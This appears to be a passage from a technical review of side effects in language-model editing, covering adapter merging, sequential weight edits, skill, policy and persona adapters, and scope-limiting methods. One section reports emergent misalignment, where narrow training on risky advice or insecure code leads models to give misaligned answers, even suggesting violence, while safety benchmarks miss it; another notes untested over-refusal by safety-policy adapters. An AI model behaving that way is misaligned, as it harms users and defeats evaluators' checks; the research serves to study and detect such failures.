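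The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on new SQuAD passages. With each passage's own adapter, Doc-to-LoRA scored 66.8 and SHINE scored 56.8.

| Documents merged | Average of updates, rank 8 | Average of latents | Latent Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, 2 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, 5 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 29.8 |
| Doc-to-LoRA, 10 | 15.5 | 18.6 | 21.0 |
| SHINE, 2 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 50.2 |
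| SHINE, 5 | 29.3 | 30.6 | 39.8 |
| SHINE, 10 | 23.6 | 23.5 | 30.2 |

The method had the highest score in every row, though its lead for Doc-to-LoRA with two documents is within the margin of error. It slows the drop in scores as documents are added but does not prevent it. With 50 documents, scores fell to 13.0 for Doc-to-LoRA and 21.5 for SHINE. The same models scored 10.6 and 5.0 with no document. On questions that combine facts from two documents, the version trained on SQuAD was no better than averaging latents (36% correct). Training on a mixture that included such questions raised accuracy to 42%.

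Summing SHINE adapters without scaling gave an F1 of 12.2 for two documents and zero for five, as expected from updates that point in almost the same direction. The paper's figures for combining Doc-to-LoRA adapters are harder to trust. Two summed adapters scored 30.9, about half of what Derehag found. The exact average of two updates scored 24.1, while its compressed rank-8 version scored 48.5. Compression only discards part of an update, so it should not double the score. The two versions may have differed in some other way, such as how they handled Doc-to-LoRA's fixed adapter.

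Adapters trained directly on documents also lose content when merged. In Pulici and colleagues' experiment, merging the adapters for 16 or more articles kept 87% to 89% of the open-book improvement, but only 12% to 16% of the improvement on fill-in-the-blank questions without the article. One adapter trained on all the articles together kept nearly all of both. The merging method made little difference. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) likewise compared four methods on five documents at a time and found that their scores were within about one point of each other. Training or generating one adapter from all the documents works better, as it did for the user memories, but the operator has to repeat it whenever the collection changes.

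Merging adapters can't be expected to link the facts they store. *Position: Pause Recycling LoRAs* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that if one adapter stores the fact that x leads to y, and another the fact that y leads to z, their sum will not generally take the model from x to z. The argument also covers weighted averages of adapters.

Merging adapters can damage abilities the model already had. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K's arithmetic problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval. Halving every adapter's update brought GSM8K back to 70.5% but HumanEval only to 56.1%.

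Much of the GSM8K loss came from individual adapters rather than from combining them, as the mathematics and general language adapters each lowered the score by about five points when used alone. Aharon and colleagues also found that one unsuitable adapter can make merging look much worse than it is. Including an adapter made for Llama-3 instead of Llama-3.1 increased the GSM8K loss from 9.2 to 21.7 points. Only 6 of the 80 public adapters they sampled passed their checks that an adapter was made for the right base model and that its update was not negligible.

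### Permanent edits in sequence

Each new permanent edit starts from weights that earlier edits have already changed. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by 2024 Gu and colleagues had reported that repeated edits erode basic language understanding, and Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had warned that a model damaged this way can't be edited further.

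Newer editing methods delay the collapse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The model's score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell to near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and 8,000 with AlphaEdit. When Liu and colleagues edited the instruction-tuned version of the model one fact at a time, both methods failed after about 2,000 edits. The number of edits a model can take therefore depends on how many are made at a time, and editing all 10,000 facts at once did no comparable damage.

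The formula for a single edit helps explain the difference. With k for the edited fact's input and r for the change in output that it needs, MEMIT's update has much the same form as ROME's:

ΔW = r kᵀ (kkᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where K₀K₀ᵀ plays the part of ROME's C. Since it stays the same, each edit can add a similar amount to the weights, and after t edits the total can grow in proportion to t. AlphaEdit adds the inputs of all previous edits to the matrix in brackets. That matrix grows with t, so edit number t adds only about 1/t as much, and the total 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t grows like the logarithm of t.

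Liu and colleagues instead keep two running totals, one of r kᵀ and one of kkᵀ, and measure each r against the original weights. After every edit, they recompute the whole update from these totals. Both totals grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays bounded. For a single layer, the result is the same as if all the edits had arrived together. These growth rates are upper limits and assume that k and r stay bounded, an assumption that fails once a model is close to collapse.

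After 10,000 single edits to Qwen3-8B with this method, 91.3% of the edits worked. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. The locality score on CounterFact was only 8.8%, down from 11.3% after 1,000. Liu and colleagues' table has no scores for the unedited model, so it doesn't show how much the first 1,000 edits lowered either score.

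Zhang and colleagues studied which part of the weights the edits damage. A weight matrix can be split into rank-one pieces of different strengths. The strongest pieces, which held just 5% of the total strength, were enough to preserve about 63% of Llama-3's performance on language tasks. Random changes of a fixed size harmed these pieces much more than weak ones. Over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits, the directions of the strongest pieces rotated until they were nearly at right angles to where they began.

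The proposed remedy, REVIVE, removes the parts of each update that read from or write to the strongest directions. Editing methods combined with REVIVE preserved an average of 86% of Llama-3's general performance after 10,000 edits. In one layer of GPT-J, MEMIT alone increased the matrix's norm from 106 to 20,947, while MEMIT with REVIVE increased it only to 163. REVIVE protected related facts less well than general ability. On CounterFact, the share of neighbouring questions for which Llama-3 ranked the old answer above the new one fell from 89.7% before editing to 62.2% with MEMIT and REVIVE, and to 48.1% with MEMIT alone.

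Other methods also avoid a general collapse. Wang and colleagues report that HiEdit stayed close to the unedited model on most general tasks after 10,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts edits into vectors that the model looks up for particular short word sequences, and kept over 96% of average performance on six tasks after 5,000 edits. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains the model on stories that introduce the new facts, and found no loss on MMLU. When the model learned facts in five batches, it forgot earlier ones only slightly, but five updates are a much milder test than thousands. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) again found that Llama-3-8B's general abilities declined as edits from older editors accumulated.

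Edits can damage a model in ways that don't lower its benchmark score. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts that it knew and that were about different subjects from the edits. In each test, the model saw a passage that confirmed the fact, reported a genuine update, or made a false claim. Anand measured how strongly the model favoured its own answer or the passage's, and how often its stronger preferences were wrong. The last column below shows the rise in this error rate, averaged over all levels of confidence.

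| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Perplexity | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 62.75% | 9.8 | 0 |
| Random changes of matching size | 62.50% | 9.9 | 0.005 |
| Low-rank adapter, cautious settings | 62.75% | 29.0 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50% | 11.5 | 0.102 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50% | 30.7 | 0.164 |

The cautious adapter left the MMLU score unchanged but made the model much worse at judging which passages to believe. It also tripled perplexity, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because random changes large enough to raise perplexity to 26 and cut MMLU to 37% increased the error in these judgments by only 0.088. In a deliberately hard test that gave the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document with every question, accuracy fell from 59% to 47% with the adapter and to 45% with MEMIT.

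Three of the five combinations of model and editor that Anand tried fell to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Their edits still succeeded every time, and their locality scores looked normal. Anand computed the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use to protect other knowledge from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made those editors less stable. But one of the three failures involved a low-rank adapter with more aggressive settings, and that adapter doesn't use those statistics.

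## Side effects when the edit changes behaviour instead of a fact

Correcting a fact should change only a few answers, whereas a request for a skill, a safety policy or a persona should change many, including answers to questions that nobody thought of when writing the request. That makes it much harder to say which answers should stay the same. A tester can't assume that random questions are unrelated to the request, because it may apply to some of them.

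### Deciding what should stay the same

Suppose a skill document tells an agent (a model that works in steps and can use tools) to search before answering and to keep its answers short. The agent then answers a long arithmetic problem in three words, without showing any working. This is a side effect if the document was only about research questions, but it is the intended result if the operator wanted short answers everywhere. The document may not make clear which applies, so anyone who puts arithmetic on the list of unrelated questions has to give a reason.

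The scope of a persona edit is part of every answer instead of a set of inputs. For example, a request to write like a cheerful teenager should change only the tone, but in every answer. Tests that compare the edited model's word probabilities with the original's would count every cheerful sentence as damage, so the tester has to check whether the facts and calculations are still right.

| Request | What should change | What should stay the same | A revealing test question |
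|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: search, then answer briefly | The steps taken on research questions | Arithmetic, long-form writing | A research question whose answer needs a long explanation |
| Policy: protect private data | Answers to requests for other people's data | Answers to harmless requests | How to remove one's own address from a website |
| Persona: cheerful teenager | The tone of every answer | Facts, calculations, warnings | A medical question that calls for a serious warning |

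*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypernetwork to generate steering vectors, which are added to the model's internal state at one layer. One of the steering requests is to write in C/C++ syntax. A judge model gave each output zero to two points each for following the user's original instruction, following the steering request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it doesn't show separately whether the model still does what the user asked. On new steering requests to Gemma-2-2B, vectors generated from both the request and the user's prompt scored 0.608, compared with 0.373 for vectors generated from the request alone. Every test prompt was within the edit's scope, so the scores don't measure locality. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering fewer token positions could reduce off-target effects.

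Evaluations of adapters that imitate a particular user can also miss side effects. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) reports that generated adapters had the best or nearly the best word overlap with reference texts on three personalisation datasets. An adapter could score well on this measure and still make the model worse at other tasks.

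### A wrong skill that works as well as the right one

Li and Chen (2026), in *SKILL2STEER*, turn a skill document into small changes to the vectors that pass from one layer of Qwen3-8B to the next. The frozen model reads the document, and a generator with 537 million parameters produces two thin matrices for each of the 36 layers. If h is a token's vector as it leaves a layer, the model adds

Δh = α W_up σ(W_down h).

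This has the same form as B(Ax), with W_down as A and W_up as B, except that the function σ(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is applied to each number z in between. σ(z) is 4.97 when z is 5 but only −0.03 when z is −5. The shift could therefore be almost zero for inputs that make these numbers strongly negative, whereas a plain adapter would give them the opposite of the change it makes when the numbers are equally large and positive. But the training covers only skill documents and expert actions, so the generator isn't trained to keep the shift near zero for unrelated inputs.

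The system was tested on 3,125 questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia up to four times per question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on the 1,500 questions that need only one fact.

| Shift installed | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5 |
| From the right skill document | 46.6 |
| From a wrong document for the same kind of task | 46.3 |
| From a wrong document for a different kind of task | 47.9 |
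| Average over nine skills | 47.1 |

By the formula that Pulici and colleagues applied to swapped Wikipedia adapters, the two wrong documents recover 96% and 116% of the improvement. The direction of the shift still matters. On 600 questions, random shifts of the same size scored 37.3% and 40.2%, no better than the 40.5% with no shift.

Li and Chen conclude that the shift contains a general habit rather than the content of a skill. With the shift, the model's average output fell from 2,238 to 45 characters per step, and the model began with a search 99.9% of the time. If a document about another task produces the same habit, users may be unable to limit an edit's scope by adding wording such as "only for research questions" to the right document. Li and Chen tested one family of tasks on one model, and they don't claim that the finding extends to skills that differ in their facts.

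They report no results on tasks outside searching, such as mathematics, coding or ordinary conversation. The closest evidence comes from harder questions that combine several facts. With the shift on throughout, the model answered only 25.7% correctly, compared with 25.2% without it, because it kept its answers short when it needed to reason at length. Removing the shift after the first search raised the score to 30.0%. Since short answers offset most of the shift's benefit on these questions, they could well do harm on mathematics problems, though nobody has tested this.

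Li and Chen report an improvement of 9.8 points over the frozen model, but their frozen scores match those in the earlier *LatentSkill* paper on every dataset. The gain is only about 6 points when measured against their own runs without a shift, which average about 31.6%.

### Scaling and combining skill adapters

*LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's architecture to generate ordinary rank-8 adapters from skill documents. It trains the generator on about 171,000 skill documents, then on 737 records of another model completing tasks. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the adapters raised success from 43.6% to 74.3% in familiar settings and from 47.0% to 69.4% in new ones. Putting the skill in the prompt instead gave 52.9% in familiar settings and 56.0% in new ones.

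Adapters for different skills are nearly the same. Before the second stage of training, the average cosine similarity between adapters for household skills and adapters for search skills was 0.910, and the second stage raised it. By the formula used earlier for SHINE's document adapters, more than nine-tenths of the squared norm is common to all of them. This fits Li and Chen's result. They also found that an ordinary adapter made from the wrong skill did as well as the right one on single-fact questions.

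Both studies varied the strength of the update, where 1 is the strength the generator produces. The *SKILL2STEER* scores are for single-fact questions, and the *LatentSkill* scores are for familiar ALFWorld settings.

| System | Strength | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL2STEER | 0 | 38.5% |
| SKILL2STEER | 0.5 | 34.1% |
| SKILL2STEER | 1 | 46.6% |
| SKILL2STEER | 1.5 | 22.2% |
| LatentSkill | 0 | 43.6% |
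| LatentSkill | 0.6 | 74.3% |
| LatentSkill | 1.2 | 22.9% |

In new ALFWorld settings, success at strength 1.2 fell to 8.2%, so an update that is somewhat too strong leaves the model worse than no update, even on the task it was made for. How the operator chooses the strength also matters. The best of the nine strengths tried in familiar settings gives exactly the headline score of 74.3%, so the researchers may have chosen the strength on the same episodes they report. The best strength also varied between chores, and using 0.6 for all of them in new settings lowered success by up to 22 points on a single type of chore.

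Weakening a skill adapter to remove its side effects can also remove its benefit. SKILL2STEER gives none of its benefit at half strength. LatentSkill leaves more room to lower the strength, but its experiments don't show whether side effects shrink faster than the benefit.

To test combinations, the researchers added together two skills, one for picking up objects and one for examining objects under a lamp. The test had only 31 episodes, all of them lamp tasks.

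| Adapter | Lamp tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Lamp skill only | 21 of 31 |
| Picking-up skill only | 19 of 31 |
| Both adapters added together | 20 of 31 |
| One adapter from both texts joined | 19 of 31 |
| Separate parts, with shared advice included once | 25 of 31 |

The last method splits each document into parts, generates an adapter for each part and adds the adapters up, so that advice common to both skills counts only once. It completed four more tasks than the lamp skill alone and failed none that the lamp skill had completed, but a difference of four tasks could easily be luck. In the paper's main results, LatentSkill without merging completed 24 of the same 31 tasks, so most of the gain comes from an unusually weak baseline. The researchers didn't test whether the combined adapter could still do picking-up tasks.

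*LatentSkill* also reports that adapters generated from shopping skills raised the score from 10.3 to 23.9 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site that was absent from the training records. This shows that the generator can handle a new skill, but it doesn't show that an installed skill leaves performance on other tasks unchanged. All the main experiments assume that the agent has loaded the right skill, and none measures a household adapter's effect on general knowledge, arithmetic or conversation.

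### Safety policies that are switched off

A service might need different safety policies for different countries or age groups. With eight policies, a separate model for every combination would mean training 256 models. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, instead generate an adapter for whichever policies the operator chooses. A frozen encoder turns each policy into a vector, and a small attention network combines only the vectors of the chosen policies. Another network turns the result into one rank-32 adapter that every layer shares. The model itself generates the training answers, with different sets of policies in its prompt.

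The experiments used two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. With every policy on, the share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose from 70.8% to 90.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 80.0% to 97.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Putting the policies in the prompt instead gave lower shares, 87.5% and 93.6%.

The experiments don't test over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Over-refusal is some cause for concern because the training data comes entirely from the eight harm categories and includes no ordinary requests. According to the abstract, policies can be adjusted "without sacrificing task performance", but the reported results cover only safety and how often the reasoning mentions each policy. They don't cover mathematics, coding or general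 knowledge, although the adapter changes the model's reasoning before every answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang did examine what happens to the policies left out. They switched off two of three policies at a time and had a GPT model count how many of the model's reasoning texts discussed each one. These are the counts for the larger model:

| Policies switched off | Misinformation | Privacy | Sexual content |
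|---|---|---|---|
| None | 266 | 172 | 97 |
| Misinformation and privacy | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| Misinformation and sexual content | 75 | 183 | 62 |
| Privacy and sexual content | 359 | 79 | 66 |

Switching a policy off reduced discussion of it by between 32% and 77%, so the model still discussed it fairly often. When two of the three policies were off, discussion of the remaining one changed by 3% and 6% in two cases, but rose by 35% when the remaining one was misinformation. In the smaller model, discussion of the remaining policy changed by between −14% and +11% in two cases and fell by 20% in the third. The training data had no examples with exactly two policies missing, so the generator generalised to new combinations, though imperfectly.

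The answers also stayed safer than those of the frozen model. After the first stage of training, with the policy for each harmful prompt switched off, 83.9% of the smaller model's answers were safe, compared with 70.8% for the frozen model. For the larger model, the figures were 90.9% and 80.0%. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that the original models already refuse some kinds of request, but the frozen scores include those refusals, so they don't explain the gap. Part of the gap probably comes from overlap between policies. In one published example, with the sexual-content policy off, the model still refused to arrange a meeting for sex and cited the harassment and violence policies instead.

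Another of their examples suggests that the reverse can also happen, with turning some policies off weakening one that is still on. A user asks for intimate details of a musician's drug addiction. With every policy on, the model refuses, largely on the basis of the self-harm policy. With misinformation and privacy off, the model treats the request as allowed under the self-harm policy, which is still on, and answers. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but repeating such comparisons many times would be a good test of whether the remaining policies still have the same effect.

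### Changing one moral judgement

A moral judgement falls somewhere between a fact and a behaviour. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) tested 1,200 edits to GPT-2 XL that each replace the model's judgement of one action. For example, an edited model should say that confessing to a mistake demonstrates "self-incrimination" instead of "accountability". They compared a trained low-rank adapter with ordinary fine-tuning and three editing methods: ROME; SERAC, which sends relevant questions to a second model; and IKE, which puts examples of the edit in the prompt. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1. The last column shows the average change in probability on related actions whose judgement should stay the same.

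| Method | Edited sentence | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Change on related actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| Low-rank adapter | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

The new judgement carried over to reworded actions much better with the adapter than with ROME, which depends on the exact words for the action. But some of the rewordings are debatable. Ripa and Davies suggest "bending the rules during an exam" as a rewording of cheating, and someone who wanted a new judgement of cheating might not want it to apply to that too, so what counts as generality here could also be a side effect.

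Ripa and Davies warn that their test of locality is limited, so the tiny changes in the last column may be less reassuring than they look. One likely problem is that the test measures absolute changes in probability. If the model gave "accountability" a probability of 0.002 before the edit and zero afterwards, the change would be only 0.002, even though the judgement had vanished. Another of their checks supports this explanation. Before any editing, the original judgements had the clearest lead over the new ones for utilitarian examples, a small lead for examples based on moral rules, and almost none for those based on care or virtue. The adapter's changes on related actions follow the same order, at 0.0024 for utilitarian examples, 0.0011 for moral rules, and zero for the other two. The test may therefore have found little damage because GPT-2 XL had few firm judgements to lose.

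### How far a small trained adapter can reach

Training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in GPT-4o, which suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced it with a single rank-one adapter. Drake and Eberstadt's adapters for insecure code also had this effect.

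Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained the adapter on risky financial advice, multiplying BA by a scaling factor of 256. They sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse the misalignment and even to keep further training on risky advice from bringing it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

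The experiment also shows that the side effects a tester finds depend heavily on which unrelated questions are chosen. The adapted model gave harmful answers to harmless questions. StrongReject, a test of harmful requests, gave no strong sign of this misalignment because the model responded to such requests much as before. A tester who used only standard safety benchmarks would have concluded that the edit was local.

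A test of harmful compliance can miss other damage that an adapter does. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer responses that people had rejected. When people had rejected the responses as harmful, the adapted models complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for models with adapters trained on good responses. The adapters were trained to produce this behaviour, so it isn't a side effect. When people had rejected the responses as unhelpful, compliance was 15.3%, which suggests little spillover into harm. But the test didn't measure helpfulness, so these models could have become much less helpful without any effect on the score.

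Paul's experiment also shows why safety scoring should include a check that the text makes sense. Some other adapters made the model just repeat words. One automatic judge marked 99.4% of that output as unsafe, but GPT-4o found no harmful answers in a sample of 300.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that addresses several of these problems. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice. For each training set, the benchmark leaves out items from the same subject area, so a model trained on insecure code isn't marked down for writing malware. It also measures general ability and coherence, to separate misbehaviour from incompetence. For 12 of the 13 training sets, the researchers trained a second adapter on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost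 no misalignment, so the bad answers cause the effect, not the subject or fine-tuning itself. Across eight models, adapters with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

Researchers still dispute why the effects of such narrow training spread, but part of the reason may be that the update acts on training questions and unrelated questions in much the same way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how training shifted the model's internal vectors on both kinds of question and found moderate to high similarity. They could also use the model's internal vectors from before training to predict which test questions would get the worst answers. Separately trained models also seem to change in similar ways. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), researchers have found similar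 directions linked to misalignment in such models, and pushing a model's internal state along these directions changes its behaviour.

These experiments show that a small update can have far-reaching effects, but they do not show that generated adapters have such effects, because in every case gradient descent fitted the adapter to many examples of bad behaviour. An ordinary skill document contains no such examples, and a generator trained on ordinary documents may be unable to produce a harmful update of this kind. However, generated adapters for quite different requests have a large part in common, and no one has checked how that part affects a model's general behaviour. Domingues and colleagues' method could test this with little change, by generating one adapter from a skill document and another from a neutral text of the same length and format, then running the same eight tests on the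 model with each adapter.

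## Keeping an edit within its scope

An adapted layer computes Wx + BAx, where W is the original weight matrix and BA is the generated low-rank update. To limit side effects, an operator can omit BAx when a question is unrelated to the edit, train the generator to make BA small for such questions, choose A so that Ax is zero for protected inputs, or rescale BA. Alternatively, the operator can leave the weights unchanged and put the text of the edit in the prompt.

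### Deciding when the edit applies

Mitchell and colleagues built SERAC in 2022 to separate when an edit applies from what it changes. SERAC stores each edit as text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Given a question x, a small network called a scope classifier estimates the probability g(e, x) that x is within the scope of each stored edit e. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second model answers x with the text of that edit as part of its input. Otherwise the original model answers exactly as it would have without any edits.

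The classifier is trained on pairs of an edit and a question, labeled 1 if the question is within the edit's scope and 0 if it is outside. The table shows results with ten edits at a time. The first figure in each cell is the share of in-scope questions answered correctly, and the second is the share of out-of-scope answers that changed. "Retrieve and prompt" uses the same classifier but puts the edit in the frozen model's prompt instead of using a second model.

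| Test | MEND | Retrieve and prompt | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings, and random unrelated questions | 82.3% / 18.7% | 48.7% / 3.0% | 98.6% / 0.9% |
| Logical consequences too, and similar unrelated questions | 47.8% / 25.5% | 27.8% / 2.7% | 91.3% / 2.8% |
| Fact-checking | 59.8% / 2.1% | 62.7% / 1.0% | 87.7% / 5.1% |

Most of SERAC's remaining errors come from the classifier. In fact-checking, it correctly classified 99.3% of easy out-of-scope claims but only 70.6% of hard ones. Two claims may differ only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths in the United States, and a classifier that turns each claim into a vector before comparing them can lose that difference. A classifier that processes the edit and the claim together cut the share of changed answers from 24.7% to 7.4%. But it must run once for every stored edit, and with ten edits a claim took 19 milliseconds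 instead of 7.

False matches also reduce accuracy. When the second model received out-of-scope questions, it gave the expected answer to only 12% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. False matches should become more common as edits accumulate. If a classifier wrongly matches an unrelated question to a given edit once in 1,000 times, and these errors are independent, then with 1,000 stored edits 63% of unrelated questions will have at least one false match. SERAC lost little accuracy with 75 edits, the most that Mitchell and colleagues tried.

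Another drawback is that the second model has to answer every in-scope question, even one that needs the larger model's abilities. Switching on an adapter for these questions lets the larger model answer them instead. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called SoLA. For each edit, SoLA trains a rank-4 adapter by gradient descent and stores it with a key, which is the model's internal vector for the last token of the edited input. At the first layer that has adapters, SoLA measures the distance from the new input's vector to every key. If the nearest key is closer than 0.01, the model uses that key's adapter in this layer and in the later edited layers. Otherwise it uses no adapter. SoLA chooses before any adapter has acted, which avoids one of the problems with Derehag's gates.

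SoLA freezes each key and adapter after training. An earlier method, MELO, groups edits into clusters and moves the cluster centres as new edits arrive. Luo and colleagues found that the more often the centres moved, the more often MELO picked the wrong adapter.

They compared the methods on sequences of edits to three small models: BERT, which sorted court documents by topic; T5-small, which answered zsRE questions; and GPT-2 XL, which they trained to correct false sentences in biographies. The first figure in each cell is for edited inputs and the second is for inputs left out of the editing. The left-out inputs came from the same collection for the court documents and from other datasets for the other two tasks. The third figure in the biography column is for sentences in the same biographies that were already correct.

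| Method | Court documents (accuracy) | zsRE (F1) | Biographies (perplexity, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.31 | 8,184 / 133 / 10.0 |
| GRACE | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 15.8 / 7.1 / 10.0 |
| MELO | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.98 | 17.5 / 1.04 / 2.7 |
| SoLA | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 15.2 / 1.01 / 7.4 |

SoLA's lead over MELO is small, and MELO did better on the correct sentences. But MELO's better result may itself be a side effect, since an adapter trained on biographies may help a model predict other sentences from the same biographies. A score for the unedited model would show whether this happened, but the table doesn't include one. A perplexity near 1 means near-certain prediction, which GPT-2 XL can't achieve on ordinary web text, so the perplexities of 1.01 and 1.04 may be ratios to the unedited model's perplexity.

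Results on larger models suggest that some of these methods apply edits to unrelated text. After edits to Llama-3-8B, perplexity on unrelated text was 144 with SoLA, 153 with MELO, 244 with GRACE and 246 with SERAC. All four leave the original weights unchanged, so their scores should be identical when no edit is active, unless the tests differed in some other way.

The operator can undo an edit by deleting its key. Luo and colleagues demonstrated this on five questions. T5-small originally dated the 1905 Tsetserleg earthquake to 20 February, gave the correct date of 9 July after the edit, and went back to 20 February once the key was deleted. Deleting three other keys also restored the original answers, and the fifth edit, whose key they kept, still worked. They describe this as the first reversible editing method, but deleting an edit from SERAC's list would have the same effect.

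With SoLA, locality depends much more on the key check than on the adapter. On court documents, accuracy on edited documents ranged from 0.61 to 0.95 as the adapter's rank or the layers it acts on changed, while accuracy on the others stayed at 0.96 or 0.97. The weak point is therefore the check's distance threshold. If it is too small, a reworded question won't activate the edit, and if it is too large, a question about a neighbouring fact will activate it. A plot by Luo and colleagues shows five questions lying close to their rewordings, but their tables don't score rewordings separately.

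Cheng and colleagues use a much simpler check for Doc-to-LoRA. Their gate turns the adapter on only if the question and the document share a word of at least four letters, not counting common words. Their strengthened adapter had cut Gemma's TruthfulQA score from 31.5% to 20.2%, and adding the gate raised it to 31.2%. The gate still turned the adapter on for 66 of 69 questions about well-known facts that a document contradicted, so the success rate on those questions stayed at 71%.

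The gate misses some rewordings, such as "What did WHO ban?", which shares no long word with a document about the World Health Organization. The gate opened for 17 of 20 questions with synonyms or abbreviations. Adding a list of 30 abbreviations and accepting three-letter words raised the count to 20.

Neighbouring facts are probably a bigger problem. Arithmetic problems and popular misconceptions rarely share a word with a short document that moves the UK's capital from London to Birmingham. But a question about the mayor of London shares the word "London", so the gate would turn the adapter on even though the answer should stay the same. A long document will share a word with almost any question, so the gate would almost always turn the adapter on.

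### Training the generator to stay silent

Doc-to-LoRA's training data has no questions unrelated to the document. *Doc-to-Atom* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds such questions and trains the system to produce as little change as possible for them. It also replaces the single adapter for each document with many small ones.

A large model, MiniMax-M2.5, first splits the document into "atoms", each of which states one fact, event or step. The generator gives every atom a key and a small adapter. When a question arrives, a router compares it with the keys, selects up to eight atoms and gives each a weight w. The adapter for that question has the factors

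A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … and B = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + …

Multiplying these sums produces cross terms such as w₁w₂B₁A₂. Merging adapters by averaging their factors also produces cross terms, but here the generator trains with the sums in place, so it can learn to account for the cross terms.

For the unrelated questions, Diao and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.5 write questions that mention people or topics in the document but that the document doesn't answer. This is a sensible choice, since such questions are much harder to recognise than questions about football. For each one, training penalises

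|A|² + |B|², added up over all the adapted matrices.

If either factor reaches zero, the frozen model's behaviour is unchanged. The penalty on the factors depends only on their size, so it needs no comparison with the frozen model, but it can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. MEND's locality penalty instead compares the model's predictions before and after the edit. The router has a separate loss, which gives a wrongly chosen atom three times the weight if it is one of the atoms most easily mistaken for a relevant one.

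The design may have a flaw. Diao and colleagues write that the router gives near-zero weights when a question is unrelated, but they define the weights with a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to one. If the router picks a single atom, that atom's weight is one. Without some further cutoff, the router can't turn every atom off. Training could then lower the penalty only by steering unrelated questions towards atoms with small adapters, or by shrinking adapters that relevant questions may need. A separate gate can scale the update down, but it depends on the question only through the same weights.

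To test the system, Diao and colleagues paired documents with unrelated questions and told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the document didn't support an answer. The table gives the F1 score against that reply for four of the 13 test sets. It uses the released version of Doc-to-LoRA.

| Test set | Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma | Doc-to-Atom, Gemma | Doc-to-LoRA, Qwen | Doc-to-Atom, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
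| SQuAD | 7.6 | 85.3 | 42.6 | 54.1 |
| DROP | 3.1 | 92.0 | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 8.5 | 90.0 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| QASPER | 1.2 | 58.1 | 43.1 | 90.7 |

Doc-to-Atom refused more often on all 13 sets with both models, but this doesn't show that its edits stay local. A model with an adapter about a bridge should still say Jupiter when asked for the largest planet, yet a model that replied "unanswerable" to everything would get a perfect score on this test. There is also no score for the frozen model, which an adapter with no effect would match. Testing locality would require asking the same questions without the instruction to refuse and comparing the answers with the frozen model's.

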